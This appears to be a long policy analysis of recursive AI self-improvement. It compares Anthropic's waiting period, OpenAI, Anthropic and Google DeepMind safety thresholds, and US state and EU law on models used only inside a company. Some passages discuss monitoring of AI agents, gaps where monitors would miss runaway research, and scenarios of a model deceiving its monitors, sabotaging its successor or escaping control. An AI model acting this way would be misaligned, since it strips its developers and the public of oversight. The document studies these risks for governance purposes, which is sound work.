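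In the 240-day example, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 6%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 25% to 38%. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because the previous model could keep working during the wait. But the wait matters more as the cycle gets shorter. If a company could train a new model every week, a 60-day wait would stretch each cycle to 67 days. Even if training took no time, the wait would limit the company to about six cycles a year.

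Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would prevent the kind of explosion in which the time per round shrinks towards zero, and give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. It wouldn't limit how much a company gains in a single round. During the wait, a company could also improve the harness around an old model without training a new one, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

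The waiting period largely avoids the problem of defining self-improvement, because an inspector mainly needs to know when the model was finished and what staff then used it for. Someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier and what counts as exempt safety work, and the second decision may be harder. Pachocki points out that progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress on capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, helped align early AI assistants and was also key to making them useful. A broad exemption could therefore let staff keep using the new model to improve its successor, but narrowing it could delay the alignment work that the wait is meant to allow.

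The same connection is the best argument against stopping AI research, because researchers may need more capable AI to solve alignment. It's a weaker argument against a slowdown, since Amodei thinks researchers can still learn plenty from existing models. Pachocki prefers to focus automated research on alignment and have developers slow down when they lack confidence in its results. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have shared safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

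Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected to the November plan for other reasons. He argued that Amodei said a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, and that leading companies would end up writing rules that keep others out. The second objection applies more to expensive audits than to the waiting period, which covers only models that advance the frontier and so would burden the leaders most. The worry about officials is harder to answer. An agency with the power to extend the wait could do so for political reasons, and the essay's critics would want to know who could overrule it.

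thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he wouldn't, then competition with China isn't his real objection. thezvi also found no explanation of why Amodei believed that Anthropic could build AI safely, or that it would notice and stop if it couldn't.

### What had changed by December

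Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

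ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic's pace had doubled since the year before. The delay is small by comparison. Even if it stopped all progress for six weeks, the doubled pace over the other 46 weeks of the year would still produce about 77% more progress than a full year at the old pace.

Other companies didn't stop either. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, then paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), a Bulgarian news article, Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to slow their work rather than stop it.

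Amodei also says that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each of two successive US models had to wait 90 days and Chinese companies didn't wait, the delays could use up six months of that lead. A waiting period that only US companies observe may therefore be workable for a year or so, but probably not for many generations of models.

### If no new model were ever released

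According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this could still use the withheld model to build its successor. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer already expected AI labs to keep models that can do research to themselves, partly to keep a competitive advantage and partly because chips used to serve customers aren't available for research. The table shows which proposals would still limit such a company.

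| Proposal | Would it still bind if nothing were released? | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Yes, because it covers development | Let weaker AI systems build their successors |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Yes, because it limits training and research | Use existing AI applications |
| The Beijing red line | Yes, wherever the AI runs | Continue with a person approving each step |
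| Co-improvement | It sets no limit | Anything, though people should take part |
| Howard's rule | Only if unreleased models count in the ranking | Let a lower-ranked model do the research |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | It asks for tools and sets no limit yet | Anything |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Yes, because it covers the company's own research | Use the older model, or do safety work with the new one |
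| Musk's suggestion | No | Everything except offer the model to the public |

Amodei's November outline also includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, even if the company never releases it. But outsiders can't see when a company finishes a private model or how its staff use it. Anthropic could break its own 14-day rule without anyone outside noticing, unless an embedded evaluator had access to the records of internal use. In December, thezvi wrote that AI labs were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access the labs had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

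## What the companies' own thresholds stop

Outsiders can't see how a company uses a private model, so for now the companies mostly police themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set capability thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. They deal mainly with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but by 2025 all three also had thresholds for AI that can do AI research.

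Crossing most of these thresholds leads to better protection against theft, or to a written argument that the model is safe enough to use. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to stop development in some circumstances. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise. OpenAI's promise applies at a certain level of acceleration, but the company might not recognise that level until long after the acceleration had begun.

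### High and Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made AI self-improvement a separate category with two levels. The company had previously treated it as part of "model autonomy", and separated it because of the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. A model is Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI gives two indicators for Critical, and either is enough:

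- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The company has to keep up this pace "sustainably for several months".

OpenAI's example of a fifth of the time is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks per generation at the old pace.

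OpenAI generally requires safeguards before it deploys a model it rates High. For a model rated Critical, it requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. But for self-improvement, the only specific requirement at High is security, such as encryption, restricted access and constant monitoring for intruders. These controls make the model harder to steal but don't limit what OpenAI's own researchers do with it.

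The High level for cybersecurity is stricter, since it requires OpenAI to have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before a large internal deployment. It is odd that self-improvement has no such requirement, because it is almost entirely about internal use. Another part of the framework partly fills the gap by calling for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any category.

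OpenAI describes High as an early milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety and security work needed at Critical. When GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in November 2026, the company did more than the minimum, including testing the model's behaviour before wider internal use. A company that did only what the self-improvement entry requires could secure the weights of a High model and then have every researcher use it to develop the successor.

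At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this would let OpenAI resume once it had written the safeguards down. OpenAI probably meant something stricter, since its framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. But the framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High, so in 2025 it was unclear what would end a halt. It also doesn't say whether staff would have to stop using the model for research. A halt would achieve very little if OpenAI stopped developing model B but kept using it to build model C.

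OpenAI uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) broadly when asking governments to track it, and much more narrowly in the framework, where RSI would oblige the company to stop. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) used "early signs" of RSI to mean only that AI was speeding up AI development. If the framework had used that meaning, the company's existing models might already have been close to triggering a halt.

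### Thirty months of progress

The lagging indicator can only confirm an acceleration that has already happened. Suppose OpenAI's research suddenly speeds up to five times its 2024 pace, and the company takes "several months" to mean six. By the time it declares the model Critical, it has made 30 months of progress at the old pace, two years more than it would have made otherwise. If a new generation arrives every four weeks, it has finished six generations and is halfway through a seventh.

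If "several" means three, the figure is 15 months. But the pace is unlikely to jump suddenly to five times the old one. If it had climbed steadily from one to five times over the previous year, that year would have added 36 months' worth of progress to the 30 from the six months at five times, for a total of 66. And if the pace doubled to ten times halfway through the six months, they would contain 45 months' worth instead of 30.

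A large acceleration could also fail to meet the indicator. In the earlier 316-fold example, full automation made progress ten times as fast at first. If software efficiency stands in for model generations, the pace stays above five times the old one for just under three months. A company that read "several months" as six would never declare the model Critical on this indicator.

OpenAI could act sooner. It could recognise a superhuman research agent by testing it, before the agent had built anything. It also requires additional safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, though it doesn't explicitly require a halt for them. The 30 months are therefore the delay if OpenAI misses the earlier signs, and it could easily miss them. The framework has no test for a superhuman research scientist, and staff are most likely to disagree about whether a model qualifies when they judge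 the parts of research that are hardest to check, such as deciding what to work on.

Under OpenAI's criteria, a tracked category must involve harm that is immediate or irreparable. Waiting for several months of evidence seems a poor way to monitor for such harm.

### The LessWrong critique

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 LessWrong post, bases its main objection on this delay. It estimates the accumulated progress at roughly three years, slightly more than the arithmetic gives, and assumes for the sake of argument that the pace levels off at five times the baseline. The post also rejects the leading indicator, arguing that it is too late to act once a model does AI research better than the best humans.

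That is slightly overstated. A superhuman researcher would still need time and chips to build a successor, so if OpenAI recognised one on its first day, it would halt before most of the extra progress happened. The post's more convincing objection is that OpenAI doesn't explain how it would recognise such a researcher.

The post makes a similar complaint about the lagging indicator, because OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how to compare releases. To show how poor the available measurements are, it cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly pretraining becomes more efficient, which has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that even a fivefold acceleration might be within the uncertainty. The ends of that interval differ by only about a factor of three, so a fivefold change should show up eventually. But several months is a short time in which to detect it,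 and much recent progress has come from RL and tool use, which researchers measure even less well. A company that wanted to keep going could probably find a measure that showed less than a fivefold acceleration.

OpenAI also makes this judgement alone. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside group had evaluated. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a US government institute had tested for biological risks, and three outside groups had tested for cyber risks. A practical reason for the difference is that an evaluator can test whether a model writes malware by giving it tasks, but would need months of company records to tell whether it had sped up research. METR later did such an analysis for Anthropic using non-public data, so the difficulty doesn't justify excluding outside evaluators.

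At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The company's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates) appoints the group's members and makes the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI notes that the group can't "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. This is a real check, but to use it the directors would have to know enough about the research to disagree with the people running it.

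The post's final objection is to an "escape hatch". If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are serious, and the public announcement would be embarrassing, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and it would be deciding just when a rival had moved ahead.

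As a replacement, the post proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Two months is about how long a good researcher needs to produce a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An independent body would measure the horizon. The post calls the number somewhat arbitrary and estimates that models will reach it in roughly two years, with the horizon doubling every three and a half months.

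This rule is clearer than OpenAI's and could apply before the acceleration, but it would be expensive to use. After two years of doubling at that rate, the horizon would be more than 100 times as long, so METR would need tasks that take people months, and would have to know how long people take on them. The rule could also miss a model that speeds up research a great deal through thousands of short tasks without ever completing a long one.

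One commenter on the post argued for stopping immediately, because every new model makes a later pause harder and nobody should trust companies or countries to keep a promise to pause. The answer was that pausing now would be ideal, but a future red line was politically easier to accept. This may be true, but a red line set in the future can also be pushed back repeatedly.

### OpenAI's rules since August 2026

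OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach, covering training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite of the company's main security document. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the 2025 definition of Critical for cybersecurity, and the company's November rating of GPT-6.2 Astra used the High level from the same framework.

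OpenAI's response to Astra's cyber capabilities gave the first indication of how it applies a Critical rule, since the instruction to halt development is the same for cyber as for self-improvement. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing. OpenAI paused some of its training but continued other work on Astra under stricter security. Either it considered the new safeguards sufficient for that work, or it does not take "halt further development" to mean stopping all development. A Critical rating for self-improvement would raise the same question, with more at stake, because the model could be doing the research that the halt was meant to stop.

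The August changes do restrict training. OpenAI now requires all RL training and evaluations involving tools to be monitored if the model is at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. For Astra, it monitors every use that involves tools. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored.

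This monitoring is much faster than a threshold that takes six months to confirm, and it applies well before release. But the investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An agent that follows its instructions and makes the next model much better does none of these things, so it wouldn't trigger the system, even if the improvement itself were going too fast.

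OpenAI also added a check before wider internal use. Lehane wrote in September that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and added protection against misuse for external deployment. A check between research and wider internal use is well placed to interrupt the loop, because that is when hundreds of researchers would start using the new model to work on its successor. But an alignment evaluation tests whether the model behaves well, so a well-behaved model could pass however much it sped up research.

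OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, has a separate set of risk tiers and lists self-improvement among the causes of losing control of a model. At the top tier, the model outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The tiers describe a model's abilities, so in principle the company could apply them before any acceleration.

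On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* came closer to answering the complaint about measurement by proposing thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. All AI companies would share these thresholds, and a developer could pass one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten on average (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 10. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

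Perplexity has an advantage over the lagging indicator because staff can measure it during pretraining, before anyone has used the model for research. A limit on perplexity could therefore work as a development gate, and it would apply whether people or AI systems had the ideas behind the improvement.

Perplexity misses a lot of what happens after pretraining. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that values are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI published its own figures, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code. A system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improved the harness around a fixed model, wouldn't change the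 model's perplexity. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

### Anthropic's thresholds and the end of its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reached the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute, which Anthropic defined as fitting two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold was roughly thousandfold growth in a year.

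The LessWrong post contrasts this twofold acceleration with OpenAI's fivefold one. Anthropic's threshold is lower, but the difference in delay is smaller than those numbers suggest. If Anthropic had waited a full year to observe the doubling, it would have accumulated 24 months' worth of progress, putting it one year ahead of the old trend. In the OpenAI example, the company accumulates 30 months' worth and is two years ahead. The more important difference is that Anthropic could act on a projected acceleration without waiting for the year to end. METR later found a doubled pace at Anthropic, which would come close to Anthropic's threshold, although METR used a different measure and a later baseline.

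Anthropic required stronger security at the lower threshold, along with a written case that it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to an acceptable level. It required security intended to withstand theft by states at the upper threshold, and expected to need a similar written case. It also promised to pause training if a model reached a level during pretraining that its security wasn't ready for. The written case made the policy more relevant to internal use than OpenAI's High level, because a misaligned model doing research could sabotage its successor without being released.

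Anthropic scheduled full assessments by progress as well as time. It carried one out when effective compute had grown fourfold since the last, or when six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. At the old rate, a fourfold increase takes a little under five months. If the rate doubles, it takes about ten weeks, so the tests become more frequent as development speeds up. This is sensible for any rule about acceleration, but it works only if the tests can still detect differences between successive models.

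In early 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed its thresholds. The model had reached the top of most of the automated tests for research ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. This is weak evidence for such an important decision, particularly since the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, but their view was probably still more informative than a test the model had already mastered.

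A commenter on *Smokey this is not Nam*, a LessWrong post about red lines, described a more general difficulty. Models must improve a great deal to go from doing brilliantly on benchmarks to being dangerous enough to justify a red line, and they do so in many small steps. A company's tests can therefore stop ruling out the danger before there is good evidence that it has arrived. Another commenter thought that if competition was pushing Anthropic to take risks it would consider reckless, the company should ask for specific regulation of how developers evaluate models.

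Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports about the company's models. It dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Kaplan's argument that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop alone is reasonable, but Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may rarely have a large enough lead for a pause.

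Anthropic has slowed down anyway. According to InfoCom, the company said its six-week delay in pretraining had nothing to do with any security incident. It also waits 14 days before using a new model for research. That wait restricts internal use more directly than anything in the 2025 policy, and it doesn't depend on anyone agreeing that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic chose both measures itself and could reverse them as easily as it withdrew the pledge.

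### Google DeepMind's levels

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and overall progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at about the same total cost.

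The acceleration level has the same weakness as OpenAI's lagging indicator, because it applies only after progress has sped up. "Substantially" gives Google DeepMind even more room for interpretation than "several months" gives OpenAI. The automation level could apply earlier, but its cost condition is strange. A model that did a team's work at three times the price wouldn't qualify, although a company short of good researchers might pay that, and the price would probably fall.

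Google DeepMind addresses internal use more explicitly than OpenAI did in its 2025 framework. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company writes a safety case and reviews it before an external launch. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced machine-learning research abilities. It reasoned that such models might act without direction and that it would probably build them into its own development process.

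Google DeepMind has to review a safety case before a large internal deployment, which puts a check at a useful point in development. How much this check can prevent depends heavily on what counts as large. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by optimising a small piece of code, which required far less than company-wide use. A small team with plenty of chips could do a lot of work on a successor before anyone had to write a safety case. The people who review the case also work for Google.

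### The rules side by side

The table gives the 2025 thresholds first for each company, followed by what it has added or proposed since.

| Rule | What is measured | Who judges | When it is tested | What it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Whether the model is worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its safety group | Before a release or a major internal agent deployment | Security during development, and safeguards before deployment; no specific limit on research use |
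| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | A superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace | The same | At OpenAI's discretion; the pace only after several months | Training; research use during a halt is unclear |
| OpenAI, monitoring (August 2026) | Unauthorised or destructive actions | Automated monitors, then staff | Continuously | RL training and evaluations with tools; for Astra, all use with tools |
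| OpenAI, alignment gate (September 2026) | Whether Astra behaves as intended | OpenAI | Before broader internal deployment | Wider internal use |
| OpenAI, shared thresholds (proposed November 2026) | Perplexity and other evaluations, then whether people can monitor the model | Left open | Before passing each threshold | Progress to more capable models, if companies adopt it |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 and 5 (2025) | Automation of an entry-level researcher; two years' progress in one | Anthropic's leadership | After fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months' worth of other improvements | Security and a written safety case; training, if security wasn't ready |
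| Anthropic, rewritten policy (February 2026) | Risks described in its Risk Reports | Anthropic | When it prepares a report | No promise to pause without a significant lead |
| Anthropic, waiting period (November 2026) | Whether a new model advances the frontier | Anthropic | When training ends | Research use for 14 days, except safety work |
| Google DeepMind, research levels (September 2025) | Faster AI progress, or automation of a research team at similar cost | Google DeepMind | Before an external launch or a large internal deployment | Release and large-scale internal use |

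## What the law says about models used only inside a company

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has its AI Act. A company can't change these laws itself, as it can its own safety policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Suppose a company trains model A, never offers it to anyone outside, and has its staff use it to build model B. All three states would require a large enough company to tell officials something about the risks, but none would require it to get approval before using A this way. It is unclear whether the EU law applies to A at all.

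### California's quarterly summaries

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, so the law can apply to it before it has a product.

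Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but A never reaches a third party, so the company never has to publish one for A. If the company later releases B, it must publish a report on B, but that report needn't mention that A helped build B.

Most of the duties that cover a model used only inside a company apply just to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews the risks before it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively".

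The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In the 240-day example, officials would get two or three summaries while the company moved from one model to the next. If a new generation arrived every four weeks, as in OpenAI's definition of Critical, the company would finish about three generations between summaries.

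A summary's contents depend on how the law defines catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Very fast research is not on this list, so a company could truthfully report no catastrophic risk if one of its models made another ten times better and both behaved well.

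The definition can also be read more broadly, because it covers the company's use of "a frontier model" that contributes to an incident involving "a frontier model", and these needn't be the same model. A company that could foresee model A building a model B that escapes control would then have to count this as a risk of using A. This seems the more natural reading, but it requires the company to foresee what B will do, which is the hardest part.

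The summaries are confidential. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), the August version of the bill still had a section on publishing assessments of internal use. The California State Assembly recorded that late changes removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports of serious incidents, but the law doesn't tell it to do anything with the summaries except restrict who can see them. The office can't order a company to stop using A on the basis of a summary.

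A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, even if the model was only used internally. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. No injury is required when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the part of the law most likely to reveal a problem with A, although the company has to notice the deception first.

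Employees could also report dangers. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger, but it protects only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without that responsibility who spends all day using one model to build another may know more about the danger than the protected staff do, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

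The revenue test leaves a more surprising gap, because California requires neither a framework nor summaries from a start-up that has investors' money but no revenue. Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million to work on RSI, which might well pay for a training run above the compute threshold. Such a company would still have to report critical incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

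### What New York removed

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a much-changed version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier draft would have treated internal research very differently.

In that draft, the New York State Senate defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it available to others. The definition exempted training or developing "the frontier model" and evaluating that model "or other frontier models". Since only the second exemption mentions other models, using one model to build another would apparently have counted as deploying the first. The draft barred a company from deploying a model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required the company to test whether someone could use the model to create another frontier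 model in a way that increased that risk. Together, these rules would have set conditions on using one model to build another, the step that matters most to RSI.

The draft also defined a large developer by past spending on compute, so a start-up without revenue could have qualified. A company about to become a large developer would have needed a written safety protocol before it began training.

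The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's revenue test and its definition of "deploy", so internal research no longer counts as deployment. A large developer still has to cover internal use in its framework and send a summary of its risk assessments every three months to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office must agree to any other schedule, and it may share the summaries with other parts of government. California's law has no similar provision for sharing. New York allows only 72 hours to report a critical incident, and its penalties are up to $3 million for violations after the first.

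One duty arises before A exists. A large developer may not develop a frontier model wholly or partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so officials would not learn from it what A can do.

New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company could therefore train a model in Texas, let only its Californian staff use it, and have no obligations under New York's law for that model, even if millions of New Yorkers used its other models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means every major one. That is right about products, but New York's law may not cover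 a model used only inside the company.

### What Illinois's auditors can check

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the state was the first to require independent audits. The bill passed the state's House of Representatives by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies much of California's law, including its definition of "deploy" and the quarterly summaries. From 2028, each large developer must have a framework and pay an outside auditor to check every year whether it complies with the law's section on frameworks. Since that section covers internal use, the audit does too. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the company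 may require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result.

An auditor could therefore find out that staff had used A for months before the review that the company promised in its framework. This would be an improvement on the other two states, where officials mostly have to rely on what the company tells them. But the auditor checks the company against its own framework, so if the framework allows unlimited use of A for research after a brief internal review, the company passes by doing that review. An annual audit is also slow for this purpose, because a company that builds a new generation every four weeks would build 13 models between audits.

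### Is A on the market in Europe?

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) attaches most duties to one of two events. "Placing on the market" is the first time a company makes a system or a general-purpose model available on the EU market. "Putting into service" is supplying a system for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union". A general-purpose model is something like A itself, while a system is something people can use, such as a coding agent built on A.

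Under the EU AI Act, a company may have placed a model on the market even if it never makes the model available to others. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If the company's engineers in Dublin use a coding agent built on the model, the company has arguably put a system into service for its own use in the Union.

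An exception covers purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. However, the Commission limits it to models without systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. A would almost certainly pose systemic risk. The European Union likewise states in Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

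A company could argue that the EU AI Act doesn't cover a model it uses only internally, because everything it does with that model is development of another. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. An early version of Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* listed pretraining and post-training among the exempt activities. One of the Act's recitals also excludes models used before they reach the market solely for research, development and prototyping. The company could also point out that the Act's clause on scope mentions "putting into service" only for systems, which might mean that a general-purpose model in internal use isn't covered.

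Pistillo (2025) tries to fit these provisions together in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, the full memorandum from Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. On his reading, the Act does not cover work on A before anyone in the company uses it, but applies once staff start to, unless the company developed and deployed A solely for scientific research and development.

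This is probably the most coherent reading, but the model with the best claim to its exception would be one built only to automate AI research, which is also the kind most likely to lead to RSI. A general assistant that staff also use for legal work and hiring would be covered because it has other purposes. To claim the exception, a company would still have to show that building commercial models is "scientific" research, and no court has settled that.

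If everyone who uses A works in San Francisco, the company can also argue that it doesn't use A in the Union. Pistillo considers whether the law could still apply through a provision on systems whose output people use in the Union, but it is unclear whether B's code would count as A's output.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with internal research more directly than the AI Act does. As Pistillo notes, it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

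That is a development gate, and its wording is stronger than anything in the three state laws, though the company still decides what is acceptable. Signatories must also report how they have used a model, including to develop other models, and outline how they plan to develop it further over the next six months, including with other AI. Officials could learn from these reports that A was building B.

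But the Code elaborates on duties in the Act, so it has the same problem with scope. If the company plans to sell A in Europe eventually, the checks begin during development, but if it will never sell A, a signatory could argue that the Code doesn't cover it. Pistillo distinguishes rules that start before release from rules that apply even when there is no release.

The table follows a large developer through the whole case, assuming that it does some of the work in each place.

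| Step | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts training A | Framework must cover A | Framework, and a disclosure statement on file | Disclosure statement; framework from 2028 | Probably nothing, unless it plans to sell A |
| Staff begin using A extensively | Review risks as the framework describes | The same | The same, from 2028 | Disputed |
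| Uses A to build B | Confidential summary every three months | The same | The same, plus an annual audit from 2028 | Disputed; weakest if A is only for research |
| A deceives its monitors in a way that shows a higher risk of catastrophe | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Disputed |
| Releases B | Public report on B | Public report on B | Public report on B | Duties for B |

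### Should the law cover internal use?

In 2025, METR and Apollo Research made the main case for regulating internal use. METR argued that a model can be dangerous before release, because someone could steal it, staff could misuse it, or it could act on its own against the company's wishes. Tests just before release come too late for all of these. Apollo's *AI Behind Closed Doors* put more emphasis on the risk of a company automating AI research in private. Capabilities could then grow very quickly without anyone outside knowing, and a few people could end up with enormous power. Pistillo adds that people might no longer be able to understand, audit or control the result.

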